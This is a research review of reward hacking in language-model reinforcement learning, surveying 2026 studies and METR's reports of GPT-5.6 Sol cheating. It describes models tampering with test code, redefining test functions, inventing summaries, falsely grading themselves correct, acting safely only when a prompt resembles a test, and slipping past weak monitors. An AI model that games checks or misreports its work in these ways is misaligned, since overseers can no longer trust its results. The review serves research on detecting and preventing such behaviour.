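Both propositions leave out some cases that matter in practice. The first assumes a smooth reward, so it doesn't apply to a judge whose score jumps when a bracket appears. Language models also write discrete words, with no obvious distance between answers. If distance means similarity of wording, the true reward isn't smooth either, because changing one digit in the solution to a maths problem can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead, but concede that the true reward in mathematics might still violate the smoothness assumption.

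### Tests on human preferences and mathematics

The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a very small step along it, and recomputes the gradient on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce the penalty. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the model spent writing answers.

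For preference training, Ackermann and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, and models from the Qwen 2.5 family. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences that trained the reward model, in place of human annotators, and later judged how often the finished policy's answers beat reference answers. For mathematics, they used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with either a rule-based check or a model judge. The table compares training with gradient regularisation, with no penalty, and with the usual KL penalty for departing from a reference model. The preference rows give win rates and the GSM8K rows give true accuracy, all in percent.

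| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Preferences, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Preferences, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
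| GSM8K with judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The runs with a judge are the clearest case of reward hacking. The judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the smaller policy's score from the judge rose sharply while its true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to write large numbers of brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge. The gradient norm ‖∇J‖ rose as the hacking began. The larger policy ended with an accuracy of 1.9 percent, down from 37.5 percent before training.

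The gains with rule-based rewards were smaller and less clearly involved exploits. On GSM8K, a model could earn up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting, and without a penalty it concentrated on the formatting. On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.8 percent accuracy without a penalty and 57.6 percent with gradient regularisation. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unpenalised model's accuracy fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent on the hardest categories and rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent on the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues count this focus on easy questions as a form of reward hacking, but it could also be ordinary forgetting, since the model earned less reward on the hard questions.

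The comparison between gradient regularisation and the KL penalty is fair for preferences, where the researchers searched for a good strength for each penalty, although they tried only one or two values with the largest model. They repeated the whole preference experiment twice more with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty both times. In the mathematics runs, they reused conservative strengths from the preference experiments. A weaker KL penalty might have done better on rule-based GSM8K, where the one they used did worse than no penalty.

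Some of their other results suggest the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works. The objective strictly requires sampling new answers from the slightly altered policy before computing the second gradient. In single runs on a summarisation task, the researchers tried this at four penalty strengths, and the best win rate was 53.0 percent. Reusing the old answers, which is less faithful to the objective, reached 58.4 percent. They attribute the difference to the extra random variation from the new answers.

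### Comparison with a penalty for departing from a reference model

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whereas gradient regularisation lets it move any distance as long as the reward stays flat. This difference matters when the reference model already produces some hacks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that under a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep their original relative odds at the optimum. If a fifth of the answers that a verifier accepts for some question are wrong before training, a fifth are still wrong at the optimum, whatever the strength of the penalty. Gradient regularisation could lower that share if the wrong answers sit on sharper reward maxima than the right ones.

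Ackermann and colleagues also studied a compromise that keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets the reference to the current policy. In theory, the optimum after k resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty k times weaker, so resets should give no extra protection against exploits. But resets did give extra protection in their summarisation experiments, which used a separate, larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. On that measure, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 78.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 62.2 percent without resets. Weakening the penalty from the start, or gradually during training, did not match this.

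The researchers attribute the difference to flatness. After each reset, the gradient norm rose and then fell, and the sharpness of the maximum and the Bradley-Terry loss fell with it. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward across 32 random changes to the parameters. These declines are direct evidence that flatter policies had more accurate rewards in these runs. But the researchers also offer another explanation, that each reset keeps the policy near a good region it has already found. The gradient norm also rose after each reset just as the reward was improving quickly, so a high gradient norm isn't a reliable sign of hacking.

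### Flat but wrong maxima

By the second proposition, sharp pairs imply errors, but a proxy without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a proxy that gives every answer the same score has no sharp pairs, but if people prefer one answer of each pair 88 percent of the time, its excess Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.33, far more than the minimum of 0.043 that sharp pairs caused in the earlier example. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out convergence to flat but incorrect maxima, and that gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking if a proxy had such maxima. They saw no such case in their experiments and knew of no proxy with this property.

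The view that exploits are fragile conflicts here with the view that optimisation makes them reliable. Many exploits might well sit on flat reward maxima. According to Li and colleagues, earlier research found that model judges accept generic opening phrases that introduce a chain of reasoning. A hypothetical judge might give 5 points to any answer with a certain stock opening, and otherwise give 5 to correct answers and 1 to wrong ones. A policy that solves 60 percent of problems honestly would then average 3.4 points, while one that almost always writes the stock opening would average nearly 5.

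A small change to both policies' parameters might lower the honest policy's accuracy to 50 percent and the other policy's use of the phrase from 99.9 to 99 percent. The honest policy would then lose 0.4 points, and the other would lose less than 0.02. The exploit has both the higher reward and the flatter maximum, because reciting a phrase takes less precision than solving a problem. The exploiting policy also produces hardly any sharp pairs, since nearly all of its answers contain the phrase and get the same score.

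The gradient penalty could still slow the spread of such an exploit. If a single parameter controls the share x of answers that contain the phrase, through a softmax policy, the slope of the expected reward is x(1 − x) times the difference of 1.6 points. The slope is 0.4 when half of the answers contain the phrase and 0.0016 when 99.9 percent do, so the penalty is highest at the halfway point and almost disappears once the exploit has taken over. A designer who watched only the gradient norm might take its fall as a sign that the danger had passed.

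This also makes the evidence from the judged GSM8K run harder to interpret. The gradient norm rose when hacking began, which would be expected whether the policy was climbing a sharp peak or crossing the steep edge of a wide plateau. Measuring sharpness after the hacking had settled would help distinguish the two. The large gain in accuracy from the gradient penalty is better evidence that this exploit was sharp, or at least that the route to it was steep.

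The preference experiments could also miss exploits, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. If it overrated responses containing some stock phrase, a policy that learned to use that phrase would have counted as an improvement.

### Robust image classifiers that rely on backgrounds

Research on image classifiers gives an older example of robustness making an unintended cue more attractive. In adversarial training, an adversary alters each training picture within a small limit to make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns from the altered pictures. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this training often increased classifiers' reliance on spurious features, which go along with the right label in training but don't determine it. Many researchers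 had thought that this reliance was why classifiers were vulnerable to such attacks, in which case adversarial training should have reduced it.

They explain this with a linear model that predicts a number by giving each feature a weight. An adversary with budget ε can increase the size of the prediction error by ε‖θ‖, where θ is the list of weights and the type of norm depends on how the budget is measured. For example, a model could put a weight of 1 on a core feature, or split that weight equally between the core feature and a spurious one that nearly always has the same value. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change to the picture, the added error is ε times the straight-line length of θ, which is 1 for the first model and √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, for the second. Using the spurious feature reduces the added error by almost 30 percent because the adversary has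 to spread its budget across both features.

If the adversary can instead change every feature by up to ε at once, splitting the weight doesn't help, because the damage depends on the sum of the weights. But if the spurious feature varies three times as widely as the core one, it needs only a third of the weight to give the same prediction, so the adversary does only a third of the damage. This kind of adversarial training therefore favours large-scale spurious features.

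Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers, ten for each kind of budget. One test measured how much accuracy dropped when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. The drop was larger than for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten networks trained with a straight-line budget and in five of the ten trained with the other kind. One network trained against strong attacks lost 18.9 percent of its starting accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7 percent for the ordinary version. Moayeri and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures with a slight red or green tint that partly gave away the label. The more closely the tint matched the label, the more accurate the classifiers were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints.

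These background cues are shortcuts, so they fail when the background changes. Still, the experiments show that training for robustness to small changes can favour whichever cue is hardest to disturb, whether or not the designer intended the network to use it. The experiments disturbed the pictures rather than the network's parameters, so the result is an analogy for gradient regularisation, not a direct test of it.

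### Other tests of the idea

Work on image generators supports the link between sharpness and hacking. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) measured sharpness as how much a reward model's score falls when an adversary slightly changes a generated picture. While training an image generator on this reward, they compared the reward's sharpness with scores from two other reward models, which stood in for human preference. The correlations were −0.80 and −0.67, so pictures tended to be worse when the reward was sharper. However, the measurements came from successive stages of training, so sharpness and quality might both have changed over time without one causing the other.

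Another approach is to disturb the reward model instead of the policy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculated how much a reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer's score from one side of its group's average to the other. They gave less weight to answers for which a small change was enough. This improved win rates over other methods in most of their tests. The method is promising for scores close to the average, but a stock phrase to which the reward model consistently gives a large bonus would keep its advantage under small changes. The paper cites a similar weakness in combining several reward models, where policies still exploit a spurious feature if all the models reward it.

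In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric account of reward hacking that doesn't depend on flatness. The main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Keeping the updates within directions taken from a clean run delayed the hacking. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) aims to improve reasoning by using a method related to gradient regularisation with verifiable rewards. Its analysis defines a correct answer as one that earns a reward of 1, so it can't distinguish a flat solution from a flat exploit.

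Li and colleagues come closer to testing an exploit like the stock phrase. They trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others. The verifier had the same number of errors in every run.

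Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the figure averaged 16 percent over ten runs and ranged from 2 to 56 percent. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points when the wrong answer was shared and still fell when it was not. This happens because all the problems update the same parameters. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, while each problem that rejects it has the opposite effect. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network, the difference between the two cases disappeared.

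A wrong answer that works on every problem is robust to environment variation, and here that robustness made it more likely to persist through training. The researchers didn't measure whether it also sat at a flat reward maximum. The results depended on the learning rate, and the highest rates amplified even the wrong answers that worked on only one problem. A strong KL penalty did harm in the case where training would otherwise have removed most of the hacks. It kept their share at its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

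The experiment also suggests that a designer should repair shared errors first. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted one shared wrong answer and one separate wrong answer for each problem, then removed one kind or the other. Either repair removed 64 errors, but at the higher learning rate, the model ended up 38 percentage points more accurate when they removed the shared answer than when they removed the separate ones.

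## When language models learn, keep or drop exploits

Li and colleagues used a tiny language model in their multiplication experiment. Other experiments from 2026 used larger models to study when an exploit becomes common and what happens to it afterwards.

### Whether the model produces the exploit

Training can reward an exploit only after the model has produced it. An exploit's first appearance is hard to study in real training runs because researchers seldom know in advance what the exploit will be. For open-ended tasks, such as giving health advice, developers often use a model to grade answers against a list of criteria. These model judges tend to give higher scores for several irrelevant features at once, such as length and flattery, and nobody has an exact measure of an answer's true quality.

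Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by giving the judge a known bias. Their environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

J + αb,

where J is the score from an ordinary judge, b is 1 if another judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The model trains on the total, while the researchers follow the two parts separately.

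They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to follow instructions in some runs and to answer health questions in others. Each run gave the bonus for one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the model's own answer, or a fixed layout. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where the bonus had created a clear gap between the total and ordinary scores and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for "clear" and "common" and used the starting step that came up most often.

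Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking, but at very different times. To explain the differences, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a good answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer did. For example, if 20 percent of good answers and 32 percent of poor ones praise themselves, the odds ratio is about 0.53. The table's last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

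| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

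On each task, hacking began later for features that coincided less with good answers. This is probably because rewarding quality also reinforces features of good answers and discourages features of poor ones. The pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. However, the two runs in which hacking began very late both rewarded self-praise, so something else about self-praise could have caused the delay.

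Self-praise also did the most damage on both tasks, although the model took longest to discover it. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark, and training without any bonus raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. In two of the health runs, the model learned an exploit but still scored slightly higher than before training, so comparing only those two scores would not have revealed the exploit.

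The two combinations that didn't lead to hacking were blessings in the instruction tasks and a fixed layout in the health tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model almost never produced these features in those tasks and might have needed much longer training to find them. They didn't test this, but their explanation fits the result that ordinary policy-gradient training is very slow to pick up rare strategies.

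Developers can also introduce an exploit by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that tests its solution. The researchers first trained open models to imitate example solutions written by another model. When as little as 1 percent of those examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the behaviour came back during reinforcement learning. Models can also learn to cheat without such examples. In the coding tasks of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), they began to rewrite the tests during reinforcement learning without any prompting.

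### An exploit that the model often failed to carry out

One of the CHERRL runs provides fairly direct evidence about fragile exploits. When the researchers explicitly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded in at least 95 percent of 300 attempts for particular words, blessings and self-praise, but in only 66 percent for the fixed layout.

This difficulty slowed the exploit's spread. In the other five runs with hacking, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after hacking began. In the layout run, its use took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent of the high-scoring answers. Because the rise was so slow, the estimated start of hacking ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold.

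But the difficulty didn't stop the exploit from spreading. With a 66 percent success rate, an attempt at the layout earned an average bonus of 0.33 instead of 0.5. If a failed attempt still got the ordinary score for quality, trying always raised the expected score. A failure would have had to lower the score by about 0.97 points, almost twice the bonus, before attempts stopped being worthwhile. For the Atari player that memorised its moves, by contrast, a single error could ruin the rest of the game. The model also failed because it lacked skill, which practice can improve, whereas sticky actions interfere with every game however long the agent trains.

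The size of the bonus barely affected how fast the layout spread. The rise from 20 to 30 percent took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that the speed depended on how hard the layout was to produce. Their training method may partly explain this result. GRPO, which many of these experiments use, generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In its standard form, it then rescales the differences so that every group has the same spread. If the bonus accounts for most of the differences within a group, doubling it changes the rescaled values very little.

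### When honest work is hard

Copying the solution to a hard puzzle takes no more skill than copying the solution to an easy one. Making a task harder can therefore lower the success rate of honest work without changing the success rate of an exploit.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested how trained models respond to available exploits. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-Codex, text versions of three puzzles and access to a mock file system. One file contained the solution, and another contained the game's source code with a bug. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to interpret the transcripts.

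The researchers made the puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle (a word-guessing game), adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling the sliding tiles of the 15-Puzzle more thoroughly. Each model played each puzzle ten times at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and puzzles, hacking rose steadily with difficulty. The individual rates are rough, because a single game changes a rate by 10 percentage points. The count may also include some innocent cases, since a model that opened the solution while looking around was counted as hacking even if it then solved the puzzle itself.

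Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models but didn't eliminate it. Pressuring the models to win had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when the prompt raised the stakes.

In another test, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive". A simpler explanation is that after the first hack, the model already knows where to find the solution. Models and runs that are more inclined to hack are also more likely to have hacked already, which raises the repeat rate even if the first hack has no effect on later ones. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this version of the game.

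Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied the difficulty of the training problems instead. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model pass wrong code by redefining the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model solved 20 percent of the problems in the hard dataset and 49 percent in the easy one. The researchers ran the training ten times on each dataset and counted a run as hacking if answers that used the loophole came to outnumber correct ones.

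Without safeguards, all ten runs on hard data ended in hacking, compared with six of the ten on easy data. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with easy data. If difficulty had no effect, a gap in hacking rates this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, and a delay this long less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the delay is the stronger result.

The compounding calculation predicts such a delay, because an exploit that always works starts 80 percentage points ahead of honest work on the hard data and only 51 points ahead on the easy data. But it also predicts that the exploit will eventually take over as long as it stays ahead. When the researchers doubled the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rate hardly changed, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the hacking. One possible reason is that a model that has learned to write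 working solutions produces fewer unusual answers, so it is less likely to find the loophole by chance. If so, a small difference in the early steps could determine how a run ends.

Harder problems therefore act much like a disturbance that harms the intended behaviour but not the exploit. A developer who uses harder problems to improve a model's skills also strengthens the incentive to use any loophole.

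### Gaming after reasoning training

Many recent models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) examined whether this training makes models more likely to game other tasks. They built eight tests that models could pass in an unintended way without much skill. In one, a model has to complete a list of written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. An automatic check verifies only that every answer is present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article it had never received. In another test, an assistant can meet its sales target only by recording an invalid sale.

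The researchers compared four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was trained from the first with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the second model gamed the tests more often, by a relative increase of 32 to 170 percent. A model that started at 20 percent would therefore end between 26 and 54 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair from the OLMo family, whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two other models in the comparison. The next smallest was 56 percent, between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

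Gaming rose by an average of 301 percent on the coding tests and 43 percent on the others. The models' training included a lot of programming, so they may have learned similar exploits there, and may also have become better at programming in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the original models made too little progress on the more complicated tests to cheat. Part of the increase therefore comes from greater ability to cheat, and we can't tell from this comparison how much comes from a greater tendency to do so.

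Letting a model think for longer also made gaming somewhat more common, though not consistently. All six models in this comparison gamed the tests more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. More thinking reduced gaming on at least one test for each model. The two Claude models gamed the tests at least as often with reasoning turned off as at any other setting.

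### Whether exploits spread to new tasks

Exploits that carry over from one task to another are robust to one kind of environment variation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, investigated this with four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole:

- In a test of compliance, the style of a prompt revealed whether it looked like a safety test or an ordinary request. Models learned to behave safely only when a prompt looked like a test.
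- In a self-grading task, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to say that every answer was correct.
- In a summarising task, the reward measured how many short sequences of words a summary shared with a reference text. Models learned to raise this overlap at the expense of a useful summary.
- In a programming task, models submitted their solutions in a file that also contained a field for the score, and learned to change the score.

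IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how these exploits began. In the compliance and self-grading games, models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more. In the summarising game, the reward favoured the exploit from the start, so models didn't need to find it by chance. The exploits appeared in almost all of the experiments.

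The two accounts differ on how far the exploits spread. IBM Research compares them to general skills that models can apply to new tasks. The conference paper more cautiously calls the transfer "structured but limited", since learning one exploit helped with some others but didn't make a model good at exploits in general. The more cautious description seems safer, because a model that has learned to alter a score field has no obvious advantage in copying phrases from a reference text.

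Exploits also spread when a "student" model learned to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" that cheated. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove if a model had learned it by reinforcement learning than by imitation, which is some evidence that optimisation can make an exploit durable. In some games, the usual measure of performance stayed the same or improved while the exploit spread, so that measure did not reveal the exploit.

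### Strategies that lock in early

Training can also produce an exploit that scores no better than the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned simple grid games from 2017 into text so that language models could play them. One of the games, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent earns points by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track, but it can also collect points without completing a lap by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. A score hidden from the agent measures its real progress.

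Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All of them learned to step back and forth. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about zero. Before training, every model did poorly on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two scores, so the training produced the exploit.

Çağatan and Zhao call completing laps the best policy overall and estimate that an agent could earn about 50 points of observed reward. But a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned only 24.1 points of observed reward. Its hidden score of 48.4 was close to the maximum, so it can't have wasted many steps. The exploit therefore seems to have earned almost as much as good play. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that when two strategies earn the same reward, training favours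 the one that is already more common. The trained models found the exploit immediately and, according to Çağatan and Zhao, never tried a full lap. Noise that slightly favoured laps would not have helped, because training had no laps to reward.

In another game, the agent can take a short route through a square where it loses points only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the points whether or not a supervisor is there. The trained models learned to take the short route. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although the researchers had to stop its training early to save money. For both models, the observed reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score.

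The researchers tried several ways of getting the models to explore. Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed its use of the short route but didn't prevent it. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference, and neither did a training method that assigned credit to individual steps.

A small bonus for unpredictability had no effect on the exploits either, and one ten times larger made the models write nonsense. This counts against the argument that maximum-entropy training favours strategies with many ways to succeed. However, the bonus rewarded unpredictability in each word, which changes how a model phrases its reasoning more than how it approaches the problem. A bonus for trying different approaches might have worked better.

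Models also kept using poor strategies that weren't exploits. In a game about reaching a goal on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Both the water and the goal end the game, and every step loses a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering. The proxy and the true reward are the same in this game, and reaching the goal would have scored much higher. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model did reach it. Training can therefore preserve a strategy because the model found it first, whether or not it is an exploit.

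The models did learn the fourth game well. It tests agents on a different arrangement of obstacles from the one they trained on, and its reward again matches what the designer wants. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved steadily, so the failures on Boat Race don't show that these models couldn't learn from reward. Telling a model what the designer wants can also help. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, another untrained model, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told.

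### Cheating in tests of frontier models

The most capable models cheat often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

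The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating, which fits the finding that models cheat more when a task is hard to do honestly.

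METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers reliable. The first may be too low, since the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The last counts exploiting the test as the skill the test should measure. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the results themselves and found none of them useful. When experts judge the work, a model has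 no test program to tamper with, but expert judgement is slow and expensive, so it would be hard to use as a reward for the many thousands of answers in a training run.

CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, provides newer figures on cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported in October 2026 that the benchmark's estimated probability of cheating was 78 percent for Grok, 75 percent for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

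In other tests, the models rank in a broadly similar order, but their levels of gaming are very different. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found the most gaming in a Grok model and the least in Claude models. In the full 21-game benchmark by Roth and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast hacked in 28.5 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9.5 percent. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 8.5 percent.

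The averages hide large differences in how often the same model uses different exploits. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug in the source code in 28 percent of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of runs but tried to change them in fewer than 6 percent. The variation between models also suggests that training a capable model doesn't inevitably lead to frequent gaming, but the benchmarks don't show which differences in training are responsible.

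### What a stronger environment removes

A developer can improve the reward or the environment so that a particular exploit no longer scores well, whereas gradient regularisation changes how training optimises the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such improvements on models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones.

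The weakest reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly encouraged refusal. After training on it, a 2-billion-parameter model hacked in 42.6 percent of its answers, mostly by refusing too much, and a 32-billion-parameter model hacked in 18.3 percent. A better reward, which also compared each answer with keywords from a reference answer, cut these rates to 25.5 percent and 11.9 percent. It removed much of the incentive to refuse everything, but models could still give the right answer and invent the visual evidence for it.

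The researchers then added points for mentioning visual evidence, again checking for keywords. The 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate rose from 25.5 to 27.7 percent, and its rate on ambiguous questions rose from 30.6 to 36.7 percent. The added check had created a new exploit, because a model could earn the points by naming objects without looking at the picture properly. In a separate task about charts, the researchers had another model judge whether the evidence matched the image, which reduced hacking. The effect depended on how hard the check was to fool, and adding more easy checks could increase hacking.

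Larger models hacked less under both of the first two rewards, whereas the larger networks in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues gamed the reward more. Both results are plausible, because greater ability can help a model both do the intended task and find exploits. But scale didn't make up for a bad reward, since with the weakest reward, 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers were worse after reinforcement learning than before. A larger model judged which answers were hacking and which were worse, so all these rates depend on its accuracy.

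The training method also affected how widely the same exploit spread under the same reward. In an extreme test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away 1 point for anything else. This exploit is about as easy to repeat as an exploit can be. With GRPO, the hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent, depending on model size. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, it was 67 to 68 percent. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's rescaling, which weakens the effect of an extreme reward. With a third method, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2 percent for the smallest model to 45.5 percent for one four times its size.

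Strengthening an environment removes only the exploits that the developer has identified. Removing them makes honest work more rewarding by comparison, unless the repair also makes honest work harder. But a model that can no longer use its most effective exploit may switch to the next best one. Penalising only visible gaming can also favour gaming that is less visible. METR said it might worry more about future models if they showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to evade detection.

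Comparing a model's answers over time can reveal some less obvious cases of hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detector that compares early and late answers in the training logs, without knowing which feature earns the bonus. It identified hacking in all six CHERRL runs where it occurred. In five of them, its estimate of the starting step was off by about 8 steps on average. In the sixth, the fixed-layout run, the exploit spread slowly and the estimate was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed the hacking in all three health runs.
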